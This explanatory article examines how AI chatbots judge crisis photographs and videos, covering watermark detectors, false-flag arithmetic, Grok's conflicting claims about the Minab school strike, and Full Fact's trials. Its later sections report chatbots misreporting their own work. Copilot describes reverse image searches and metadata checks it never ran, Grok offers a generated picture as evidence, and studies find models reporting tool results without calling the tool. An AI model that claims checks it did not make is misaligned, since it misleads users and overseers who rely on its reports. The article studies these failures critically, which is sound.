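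xAI lists no reader of watermarks or credentials among the built-in tools it offers Grok's developers, and in January 2026 NewsGuard noted that the company did not claim Grok could recognise xAI's own AI-generated content. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, but that doesn't establish that Copilot can read credentials.

In NewsGuard's tests, Gemini missed most of the Sora videos without a visible logo, but it recognised all five images from Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro, that Chomnalez and Marchl gave it after removing the visible watermark. This is probably because the images still had an invisible watermark and Gemini had a decoder for it. Five images are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the contrast with the Sora videos is large.

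ChatGPT got a similar question wrong when The Decoder's reporter gave it a Sora video that still had its content credentials and asked about them. GPT-5.2 confidently answered that the clip had none, although C2PA's public checking site could read them. If OpenAI's statement about image metadata also applies to video, the model could not check for credentials and should have said so. A user would naturally take "no credentials found" to mean that ChatGPT had checked.

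Gemini's answers can mislead in a different way, because users may mistake its judgement of an image for a technical result. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini checks for the SynthID mark and also uses "its own reasoning" in its reply. An answer based on a detected mark rests on strong evidence. But if the decoder finds no mark, Gemini may still judge how plausible the picture looks, which general-purpose models do poorly.

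Google's help page makes this confusion more likely by telling users that if Gemini detects no mark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture. But the same page says that a mark can disappear after many alterations, and that a very small edit or a very simple picture may not carry a detectable one. A negative result shows only that Gemini found no Google mark.

Gemini accepts content credentials only if they use version 2.2 or later of the C2PA standard and come from a product on C2PA's approved list. It may call other credentials invalid. That message can mean that someone tampered with the file, but it can also mean that the software that wrote the credentials was too old, wasn't on the list or had a bug.

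OpenAI is more cautious about its own checker, promising in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that the tool would draw no definite conclusion when it found neither signal. The developer version reports each signal separately, and for credentials it can give the issuer, the model and the time of generation.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, defines the checker's "detected" result to mean that OpenAI issued the credentials and that they record the use of AI. A news photograph with valid credentials from a Leica would therefore get a "not detected" result, though other fields in the result could still name the issuer. The checker doesn't accept video, so some journalists test screenshots of a clip instead, according to the EBU.

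In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone with an account. Previously, only testers such as journalists and researchers could use it, and other people with a suspicious picture had to guess which company's tool to try. The detector reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to join. Each person can make about ten checks a day, a limit that Google says is meant to make it harder to find ways of removing the watermark, according to Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector*.

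### Flags on photographs that appear to be real

Full Fact had used the media version of the detector for nearly a year, often to monitor pictures posted by British politicians. When the public version came out, Full Fact ran some of those pictures through it. The detector classified five as "made or edited with Google AI", although the people who had posted them denied using AI.

They were ordinary pictures. One showed a Welsh candidate, Niamh Salkeld, holding posters with her supporters. Another, posted by the Scottish councillor Stephen Thompson, showed a group in a car park. The others showed an MP's guide dog, an event in a church, and an MP on a tram. For Thompson's picture, the media version reported "high confidence" and highlighted the trees in the background. For the guide dog, it highlighted a patch of grass. There was no obvious reason for anyone to alter the trees or the grass.

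Full Fact calls these only likely false positives because it couldn't rule out that someone had used AI without realising, for instance to brighten a picture. Thompson said he hadn't "knowingly" edited his. The investigation didn't measure how often such errors occur, and Full Fact still considers the detector an invaluable tool.

After Full Fact contacted Google, the company brought forward an update and released it on 15 October. The public detector then classified all five pictures as "Unsure", with the explanation that AI might have made only a very small edit or that someone might have tampered with the image. This is better than a firm verdict, but it still leaves out the possibility that the picture has no mark. After the update, the detector also labelled a picture taken at a care home and posted by the Sinn Féin MP Órfhlaith Begley as "made or edited with Google AI", which she denied.

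A correct flag can be just as misleading. On 28 November 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching a football game on television with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker found a SynthID mark in it. Khanna explained the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the room. He posted another version with those photographs blocked out and added that a vent in the room was "really like that", apparently addressing people who had taken it for an AI error.

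Lead Stories found no watermark in the second version, which supports his account. The detector was right about the first version, since an OpenAI tool had processed the file. But that result doesn't mean the football evening never happened, because SynthID's detectors don't distinguish images generated entirely by AI from photographs edited with it.

The same could easily happen with pictures of a crisis. Someone who photographs an arrest or a hospital ward has good reason to blur the faces. If they use an AI tool to do it, the authentic photograph may acquire a mark that others can use to dismiss it. Young and colleagues also warn of deliberate "reversal attacks", which make authentic content appear synthetic or the reverse.

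### How much a flag proves

Google told Full Fact that checking pictures without any prior suspicion of AI editing increases the chance of a false positive, and the arithmetic supports this.

Take a detector that finds 95% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. These rates are assumptions. Gowal and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 0.1% to compare watermarking methods, but that is not a measurement of the public detector. If N is the number of pictures and M the number that carry a mark, then

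Share of flags that are false = 0.001 × (N − M) / [0.95 × M + 0.001 × (N − M)]

The table applies this to two collections of photographs. Each contains 50 marked ones, but the second consists only of photographs that somebody had good reason to suspect:

| | 10,000 photographs, 50 marked | 100 suspicious photographs, 50 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct flags | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Expected false flags | 9.95 | 0.05 |
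| Share of flags that are false | about 17% | about 0.1% |

The detector has the same 0.1% chance of falsely flagging any one real photograph in both cases, but the large collection has 9,950 unmarked photographs that it could falsely flag, while the small one has 50. Checking everything a group of politicians post is closer to checking the large collection, so a handful of false flags is unsurprising.

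The share of flags that are false also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, about 68% of the flags in the large collection would be false, but only about 1% of those in the small one. Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome together handle more than a million requests a day, according to Nairametrics' *Google Opens AI content detection tool to users worldwide* (2026). If most of those files had no mark, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce up to 1,000 false flags a day.

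Google's advice to start from a suspicion works only if the suspicion is reasonable, as it is in the second collection, where half of the photographs are marked. But people also suspect pictures because they dislike the content, as happened with the photographs of hunger in Gaza. If a thousand people doubt a famous authentic photograph and run it through a detector, their doubts don't make it more likely to carry a mark. A flag on it deserves the same caution as one from the large collection.

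### When there is no mark

Failing to find the watermark is much weaker evidence than finding it. The image may come from a generator that doesn't use the watermark, as is true of many that anyone can download and run. It may also predate the watermark, or have lost it through editing and sharing.

Suppose that 50 of 100 suspicious pictures are generated, and that only half of those 50 were marked to begin with. At the detection rates assumed above, about 76 of the 100 pictures will not be flagged, and about 26 of those will be generated. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is generated from 50% to about 34%. If sharing has damaged the marks so that the detector finds only half of them, the chance falls only to about 43%.

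Combining tools helps if they look for different marks. The public SynthID Detector covers more generators than Gemini did in August, and Meta's and TikTok's detectors cover some that the SynthID Detector doesn't. But International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide* cautions that a negative result doesn't prove a file authentic. Combining watermark readers also doesn't help with images that were never watermarked.

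Even perfect watermark detection wouldn't establish whether a picture's caption is true. A watermark in the generated picture of burning ambulances in Golders Green would have shown that the picture was generated, but the arson attack was real. The old video of a fire in Saudi Arabia that Grok placed in Tel Aviv was a genuine recording, so the absence of a watermark wouldn't have shown that the caption was false. If a generator's credentials include a date, it is the date the software made the file, which may differ from the date of any event shown.

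Camera metadata and credentials written at the time of capture can help establish where and when a photograph was taken, if they survive. If someone saw only a copy of al-Qattaa's photograph on X without this data, no available watermark check could have shown them whether the girl was in Gaza or Yemen.

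## Answers given while the news is still arriving

When the file gives no clue, an assistant has to rely on what other people have published about the picture. In the first hours after an event, they have published very little, and some of it is wrong.

### What a search can find in the first hours

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on Saturday 28 February 2026, between about 11:15 and 11:30 local time. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm in wars, cites a *New York Times* report that the first social media posts about it appeared shortly after 11:30. Within hours, Iran's state broadcaster gave the death toll as 40, and the Tasnim news agency quoted the local governor saying 51 students had died. The next day the education ministry said 149. In April a prosecutor put the final figure at 156.

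A chatbot asked about the school that afternoon had little information to use. Its training had ended before the strike. It might have been able to search the web, but the early reports were brief, disagreed about the number of dead and came largely from Iranian state media. Most fact-checks of the footage came out over the next few days.

Plenty of material already existed about older attacks on schools. The Pakistani Taliban killed more than 140 people at the Army Public School in Peshawar in December 2014, and an attack on the Sayed al-Shuhada school in Kabul in May 2021 killed dozens of girls. A query such as "school attack rubble smoke" fits articles about either attack as well as it fits articles about Minab. As an invented example, if a search engine held 200 pages about the older attacks and five about Minab, and returned ten of them at random, there would be a 78% chance that none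 of the ten was about Minab. With 200 pages about Minab, that chance would fall below 0.1%. Real search engines usually favour recent pages, so the early odds of finding a page about Minab are better than in this example, but they still improve as reporting accumulates.

Much of the newest material comes from unverified posts. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said 1 March was the platform's busiest day ever, then said 2 March had beaten it. X pays users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract, which critics say encourages people to post fake war footage. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that on 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said the war might already have set a record for AI-generated videos and images going viral during a conflict. A chatbot that searches X can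 retrieve fake posts along with genuine ones.

An assistant can also go wrong by treating a lack of independent confirmation as a sign that the event didn't happen. Like a search for a picture that finds nothing, missing confirmation is weak evidence until reporters have had time to confirm the event, which can take a couple of days.

### One video, three places

A video from Minab showed a crowd outside the smoking, partly collapsed school. A user on X asked Grok for the precise time and location. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, describes the three answers Grok gave to different people.

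In one answer, Grok said the video showed the aftermath of the 2014 Peshawar attack. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News broadcast from that year, but the footage in it looked nothing like the video. When another user pointed this out, Grok still replied that the crowds, the building, the smoke, the debris and a silver car "all match exactly", and said there had been no American or Israeli strike on an Iranian school. DW also found that footage from Peshawar looked entirely different. After the German broadcaster ZDF showed footage from Minab, Grok said it had used old material from Pakistan, according to Metzger and Schneider in *Iran-Angriff*, ZDF's own fact-check.

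The chatbot may have denied that any strike had taken place because of its knowledge cutoff. A model whose training data ended before February 2026 would have no information about such a strike, so that gap is not evidence that none happened.

Grok told other users that the video came from Kabul. In Spain, people used this answer to accuse the public broadcaster RTVE, the news agency EFE and other outlets of publishing a false picture. RTVE's *Grok amplifica la desinformación* (2026) reports that Grok gave an exact date, 8 May 2021, and kept giving the wrong answer for hours. Grok called the outlets' reports a hoax but accepted posts from accounts that offered no evidence. Open's *Grok e la strage in Iran* (2026), an Italian fact-check, notes that Grok cited the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, Al Jazeera and Wikipedia for the claim, although the pictures in the *Times* article contradicted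 it.

In one of the Kabul answers, Grok also argued that the news of a strike came only from Iranian state media, "with no independent verification possible". If nobody could have verified the strike, the lack of verification is no evidence either way. But verification was possible. The journalist Nilo Tabrizy posted the school's coordinates that same day, and her reverse image search found no copy of the video from before 28 February, as she explained in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026). If the video had shown a notorious attack from 2014 or 2021, older copies would probably exist.

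Grok also correctly told a Spanish-speaking user that a picture of the ruined school came from "today's bombing" in Minab, citing EFE and Iran's state broadcaster. When users accused it of lying, Grok said it was "just updating on verification".

That phrase suggests that Grok moved from a wrong answer to the right one as evidence came in. The dates make this doubtful:

| Grok's answer | Date in BOOM's text | Other evidence of the date |
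|---|---|---|
| Peshawar, 2014 | 1 March | The post embedded in BOOM's article carries the date 28 February, and Metzger and Schneider also refer to a post from that Saturday |
| Kabul, 2021 | 1 March | RTVE dates one such answer to 28 February |
| Minab, 2026 | Later on 1 March | The embedded post carries the date 28 February and refers to "today's bombing" |

Time zones may explain the discrepancy. India is five and a half hours ahead of UTC, so a post from Saturday evening in Europe can fall on Sunday there. None of these reports gives the hour of Grok's replies, so their exact order is uncertain, but all three seem to have appeared on the day of the strike. Grok rejected the Kabul claim in its correct reply, so somebody had already made that claim by then. Grok seems to have been giving different answers to different users rather than revising one answer for everyone.

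The language of the question may have affected Grok's answers. According to RTVE, Grok named Pakistan when people asked in German, while the answers that spread in Spain and Italy named Kabul. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* gives another example from the same war, an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date when asked in English, but connected it with Gaza when asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan, who runs the media literacy programme MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question.

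Another possible reason is that searches in different languages find different posts. Many of the Spanish posts about Kabul relied on Grok's own answer, so if Grok searched X again, it may have found posts repeating its earlier mistake. These posts would look like confirmation, although they added no new evidence.

By 1 March much more reporting was available. EFE's fact-checkers posted that the pictures did show the school in Minab. After users complained, Grok replied that it had been wrong and cited EFE. In a later reply it also listed RTVE, the BBC, Al Jazeera and Reuters, according to El Mostrador's *El día que la agencia EFE salió a desmentir a Grok* (2026). ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly found that Grok sometimes cited professional fact-checkers when it answered correctly during the war. The community note on the airport video had much the same effect in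 June 2025, when DFRLab analysed about 130,000 posts on X from the first days of the earlier war.

Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher whom Chandra quotes, says that chatbots cannot produce reliable facts "where they don't exist", as is often the case while a crisis is unfolding. That is true, but a chatbot could still have answered that the video was new to it and that nobody had confirmed the location. Waghre also argues that language models have no concept of truth and that their correct answers are often incidental. He may be right about the models, but Grok's correct answers were less random than this suggests. Its corrections followed reporting that it could cite, so its answers depended at least partly on the available reporting.

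### Asking again after the fact-check

Full Fact's trial shows more broadly how chatbots answer once a correct article is available, because its reporters repeated their questions after publishing each fact-check. The three Gemini models in the trial were 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

Full Fact lists 39 major errors from the trial, 33 from before publication and six from afterwards, but they do not involve 39 separate pictures. Five of the six later errors repeat a mistake from the first list, and one entry can cover up to four chatbots. Seven entries concern text, including Grok's false claim that the party Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

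Publication helped with some of the visual claims but not others:

| Picture or video | Answers before the fact-check | Answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated picture of a damaged cabin window on a Ryanair flight | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro: real | All three corrected themselves |
| Bengali-language campaign video for the Green Party | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash: an election victory celebration | Both corrected themselves |
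| AI-generated picture of the Golders Green ambulances | Grok: real | Grok corrected itself |
| AI-generated picture of Earth from NASA's Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro: real | Grok corrected itself; both Gemini models were still wrong |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash: real | Grok was still wrong |
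| AI-generated video of a cost of living protest | Grok: real | Grok was still wrong |
| Footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro was still wrong |

Full Fact doesn't report what the other chatbots in the table said when it asked again.

A corrected answer doesn't prove that the fact-check caused the correction, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time, and other outlets may have covered the story in the meantime. The connection is much clearer where the chatbot cited Full Fact's article, as Grok did for the ambulances and the picture of Earth.

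When a chatbot stayed wrong, a lack of reporting was no longer a good explanation, because an article about that claim was online. The chatbot may not have searched, its search may have missed the article, or it may have found the article but given more weight to its own analysis of the image. Full Fact's results don't show which of these happened.

A corrected answer can still contain outdated information. Grok had wrongly claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact's article, Grok dropped that claim but said Mamdani wasn't the mayor. He took office only in January 2026, so Grok may have taken this detail from older training data.

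Chatbots also misdated footage of the Unite the Kingdom rally held in London in September 2025. That year, Grok said a video of the crowd came from an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. In the 2026 trial, all three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of the September rally for another Unite the Kingdom march, held in May 2026. That date matched both the false claim Full Fact was checking and the more recent news. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake after publication.

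### The Glasgow fire

Grok's mistakes about the fire in Glasgow show how a chatbot can rely on a caption when an event is new. The fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026, while the war with Iran was dominating the news. Someone posted a video of it on X with a caption about "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv. When a user asked about the post, Grok largely repeated the caption, saying that it showed firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building.

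When another user asked whether an authentic photograph of the fire was real, Grok repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated. Its other error about the fire was to accept a false caption on an authentic image.

Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how reporters matched the video to one from Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. They located the photograph on a street near the station and compared it with other pictures from the scene. Full Fact doesn't say whether the BBC had published the video by the time Grok answered. There may have been no report of the Glasgow fire for Grok to find, or Grok may have missed the reports and relied on the caption. It later apologised for misidentifying the video.

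Full Fact doesn't report whether any of the chatbots that got this video wrong in its trial improved after its article came out.

### What the companies' objections change

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's use of a developer interface. Google also objected to the age of the Gemini models, and OpenAI objected to the use of links to posts instead of image files. X didn't reply to Full Fact.

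The age of the Gemini models makes less difference than one might expect. Counting each chatbot separately, the entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers:

| Chatbot | Wrong answers before publication |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than the two older Gemini models, which gives Google's objection some support. But leaving out both older models would remove only four of the 39 entries, and three of those concern text. The other 35 entries each include a mistake by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok or ChatGPT. The trial does not show how models released since then would perform.

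The objection to using the developer interface is more serious, because Full Fact doesn't say which tools it made available to the models. A model that couldn't search could only guess about an event after its training cutoff, while the same company's app might have looked it up. Grok and one Gemini model must have had web access at least some of the time, because they cited Full Fact's new articles. At least one of Grok's errors also affected ordinary users, because Grok gave users on X its wrong answer about the Glasgow video.

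Google says the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. That retest is closer to the second round of the trial than to the first. It suggests that the website can use corrections once they are available, but that doesn't help someone who asks in the first hour.

The links make the trial weaker evidence of how well chatbots judge images than of how reporting affects their answers. A chatbot that couldn't open the post should have said so. Answering anyway was an error, but a different one from mistaking a fake picture for a real one. The links matter less for the comparison of answers before and after publication, since a chatbot can find an article about a claim without seeing the picture.

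Even without these objections, the error count wouldn't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked or how many answers were correct. Sixty wrong answers would be an error rate of 30% if each of the five models had received 40 questions, but 6% if each had received 200. Neither rate would apply to everything people ask, because the questions concerned claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate. The counts suggest that Grok made major errors more often than the others if all five models received the same questions, but Full Fact doesn't say whether they did.

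## Claimed checks that never happened, and confident wording

Full Fact counted wrong verdicts, but a chatbot's answer often also describes how it reached the verdict, and its wording makes the verdict sound more or less certain. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. A chatbot might name the right city but claim it used a search that it never ran. Or it might search properly, find nothing, and still name a city as if there were no doubt. Users who can't check the verdict themselves have little to judge it by except the chatbot's description of its checks and how confident it sounds.

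### Copilot's invented investigation

The Tow Center's researchers saw an extreme example when they gave Copilot a screenshot of a press photograph from the earthquake in Myanmar. According to CJR, Copilot said it had extracted the picture's EXIF metadata and run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and the Russian search engine Yandex. It also claimed to have used Shadow Finder, a Bellingcat tool, and searched US Copyright Office records to confirm the credit. It concluded that a John Smith had taken the photograph at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

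Anyone familiar with these methods could have seen that something was wrong. The screenshot had no EXIF data to extract. Shadow Finder uses the length of a shadow at a known time to map where it could have been cast, which is a long band of places, so it can't identify a particular cathedral. The verdict also suggests that the three image searches never happened, because the Tow Center had chosen photographs that a reverse image search could trace, and three real searches would very probably have led to Myanmar.

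The list of checks is convincing because a professional might make most of them. Someone who knew a little about verification might have trusted this answer more than the single word "Moscow".

CJR found multiple cases of chatbots falsely describing what they had done, but couldn't say how common this is. Some of the chatbots' claims are harder to judge than Copilot's. GPT-5 claimed to have done a thorough reverse search for the Reuters photograph from Gaza, which may have been partly true, since it did sometimes find pages containing a test photograph.

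### How a model can report a search it never ran

A language model can't search the web by itself. It depends on the software around it, and a search normally goes like this:

1. The software gives the model the user's question and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and the search terms.
3. The software recognises the request, pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
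4. The model reads the result and continues writing.

The model can write a sentence such as "a reverse image search on TinEye found no earlier copy" even if the second and third steps never happened. The fact-checks it was trained on probably contain many such sentences.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often models report results without running any tool, using simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Across thirteen models, the rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% of runs. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' runs. In 462 of those, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer together. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the reported result was only the model's prediction of what the tool would return.

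The software was therefore part of the cause. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs in this set-up but in 93.5% when it could use its own built-in format for tool requests. Simulating the tools seems to have mattered less. In a small trial with four OpenAI models, 13.8% of answers were confident but had no successful tool call behind them when the tools were simulated, compared with 11.6% when the tools were real. Gurram tested older models and no photographs, so these rates can't be applied to today's chatbots. They show one way a report like Copilot's can arise, but Copilot may have gone wrong for a different reason, such as having no image search to call.

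A tool can also run and return nothing usable, as when an image search finds no match. The model can then report the failure or state an answer anyway. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that most tests of tool use treat these responses alike, marking both as failures because neither contains the correct value.

Sometimes a model doesn't use a tool that would have settled the question. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes 64 artificial cases in which a model needed more evidence. An automatic rule added 21 checks that the model had skipped. Without those checks, 10 of its unsupported claims were wrong and 11 were right by accident, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model checked anything. In another set-up, however, Google's Gemma 4 called the tool in all 512 of its first responses.

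People don't always notice when a chatbot invents a check. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which assistants claimed to have run code or visited a link when they had no way to do so. Some users challenged the claim, but others did not.

### Checking whether a tool ran

A chatbot's answer about whether it really ran a search isn't proof either way, because the answer is more text from the same model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 mixed three invented claims with accurate figures about a research project, all in the same confident tone. It eventually replied that it had made the claims up, but only after the author had noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents.

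The software's own record is better evidence. Developers can log every tool call and its result, and some products show users part of this record. CJR's screenshots of Perplexity, for instance, include the search terms it used to identify the flood in Valencia. Users can compare such a list with the steps the answer describes. If the answer mentions three reverse image searches but the list contains only text queries, the user has good reason to doubt the answer. A missing entry is weaker evidence when the product doesn't display every step.

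Without a record, users can still test individual claims. Some claimed checks are impossible, such as reading camera metadata from a screenshot. Users can test others by opening the links in the answer and running the image search themselves on Google Lens or TinEye. If the chatbot said that no copy existed and one turns up immediately, it either searched very poorly or did not search at all.

A log can show that a tool ran, but the tool may have run on the wrong input. To measure the effect, Gurram changed one detail in a model's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52% to 75%. In the runs where the altered call went through without an error, 71% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26% for the same tasks without the change. The models rarely corrected the mistake by repeating the call. Grok's answer about Venice probably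 went wrong in a similar way, except that Grok chose the wrong city itself, so a log would have shown real searches that were all about the wrong flood.

### A generated picture as proof

Grok went further during the war with Iran and supported a wrong answer with a fake picture. El Español's *La guerra de Irán se apodera de X (antes Twitter)* (2026) summarises the investigation by the magazine WIRED that reported the case. On 8 March 2026, Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst specialising in military material, asked Grok about a video of a destroyed neighbourhood. The account that posted the video said it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack.

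Grok answered that a post by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV was misleading people with old footage of the June 2025 war. El Español reports that Grok had both the date and the location wrong, but doesn't give the correct ones. Grok also posted an AI-generated picture of a destroyed building as proof.

It isn't clear whether Grok generated the picture or reused someone else's fake. Either way, the picture was not evidence of when or where the video was filmed. Even a real photograph of a ruined building would have proved little unless it showed the same building and had a reliable date.

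A picture can seem more persuasive than a claimed search because the user can see it, but it is also unverified and needs the same checks as the video it is supposed to explain.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Chatbots often give reasons for their answers as well as listing searches. For example, an answer may cite a number plate or a style of roof as identifying the country. Many assistants also show a longer "thinking" text, usually called a chain of thought, before or beside the answer. These reasons can describe the picture accurately even if they didn't produce the verdict, as James Hays suspected of the models in the Georgia Tech study.

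One way to test written reasoning is to remove a step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the step apparently wasn't needed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this idea to 16 models, using school mathematics problems and a task of classifying texts as positive or negative. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, less than 18% of the steps were necessary in this sense. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". The share was much higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics problems, at 54%. For Grok 4's reasoning mode on the classification task, it was only 1.4%, lower than for the same model without the mode.

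A model may have used a step in its reasoning even if removing that step doesn't change its answer. If a photograph contains a Spanish number plate and a Spanish road sign, a model could use both and still answer "Spain" with either one removed. The tests also used text, and the results might differ for photographs. Still, the tests are a good reason not to treat a chatbot's list of visual clues as a record of how it decided.

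A chatbot's stated reasoning can also leave out something that affected its answer. Earlier research found that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention such influences, and *Lie to Me* (2026) tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, for the same problem. With a crisis picture, the influence could easily be the caption. A chatbot could take "Tel Aviv" from a post's caption and then cite the shape of the buildings as its reason. The user would wrongly think that the picture had confirmed the caption.

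Companies publish little that would let users compare assistants on this point. As of November 2026, no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' stated reasoning reflects their actual reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

### When confident wording misleads

The Tow Center's researchers also found that the chatbots' tone was a poor guide to whether they were right. Chatbots that correctly called a photograph real often added "likely", "appears to be" or "clues point toward". Yet Copilot said its invented checks "confirmed" that the Myanmar photograph came from Moscow. Grok was just as definite about footage of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, beginning one reply with "Yes, this is real (not AI or fake)". El Español, which reproduces the reply, says Grok claimed in several posts that an AI-generated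 video of the tower on fire was real.

A correct answer can reasonably include a hedge. If an assistant says "likely" only when it has an 80% chance of being right, four out of five of its hedged answers will be correct. Certainty about wrong answers is a more serious problem, because the user gets no warning that the answer may be wrong. CJR doesn't report how many right and wrong answers contained hedges, so the hedges may have been some guide to accuracy. But the assistants made enough confident errors that users couldn't rely on their tone.

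Chatbots can sound just as certain when they change their answers. Gemini gave the Guardian one wrong location after another for the cemetery in Minab, and someone who saw only the latest answer might have taken it for a considered correction.

In the Tow Center's test, chatbots refused less often in the longer search modes but did not reliably give more correct answers, so these modes can leave users worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets two of ten photographs right in either mode. In the ordinary mode it declines four and gets four wrong, and in the extended mode it declines one and gets seven wrong. Someone who counts only correct answers will rate the modes equally, even though the chatbot gives almost twice as many false answers in the extended mode.

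### Why guessing pays

Many tests of language models count only correct answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this encourages models to guess (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing, and a model tuned to do well on such tests will learn to guess too.

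Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

Expected score for answering = p − c × (1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above 0, which means when p is greater than c / (1 + c). The invented cemetery example from earlier shows the effect. The assistant there gave a familiar but wrong site a probability of 60%:

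| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for naming the familiar site | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Decline |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Decline |

When errors cost nothing, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. When an error costs three points, the assistant should say that it doesn't know. (The paper itself prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

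Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose keeping such tests but stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold below which a model should decline. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

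The same scoring can also encourage answers that are too precise. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be honest. A test that accepts only exact dates gives the honest answer no credit. This may partly explain why Grok gave an exact date in August 2014 for the photo of the girl at the Gaza community kitchen, when the picture could at best have suggested a region and a rough period.

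Training on text creates some pressure to invent facts even before a model faces these tests. Kalai and colleagues show that models are especially prone to errors on facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, it can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong unless later training corrects this. Photographers' credits follow no pattern either, and the credit for a photograph newer than the training data won't appear there at all. Search can supply the credit, but if the search fails, a test that doesn't penalize errors still rewards a guess.

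The argument has limits. A penalty works only if the model can judge fairly well how likely it is to be right, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says models systematically overestimate this. An assistant that was wrongly 95% sure of Yemen would still answer "Yemen" if the penalty for an error were three points. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says the tests don't directly cause invented answers. They affect which models look good, and so what developers try to improve.

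Penalties for wrong verdicts also don't explain why Copilot described so many checks when it could have just guessed "Moscow". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* suggests that training pushes models towards detailed inventions if it rewards long and confident answers more than accurate ones. It isn't known whether that happened with Copilot, but Gurram's results show how easily a grader could reward an invented check. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when the grader only looked for matching words in the answer, and 5.6% when it also checked which tools had run and what they had returned. Three human annotators judged a sample of answers against descriptions of the tasks, and in eight cases most of them accepted a plausible result although no tool had run.

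## How open-source investigators verify the same material

Professionals actually make most of the checks that Copilot invented for the Myanmar photograph. Open-source investigators establish facts from publicly available material, in steps that other people can repeat. They save the post, look for earlier copies, try to reach whoever made the picture, work out the place and time, compare other views of the scene, and publish the evidence. They start with the easier steps because those can end the inquiry. If a video said to show a recent event turns up in an archive from 2014, for example, they don't need to measure its shadows.

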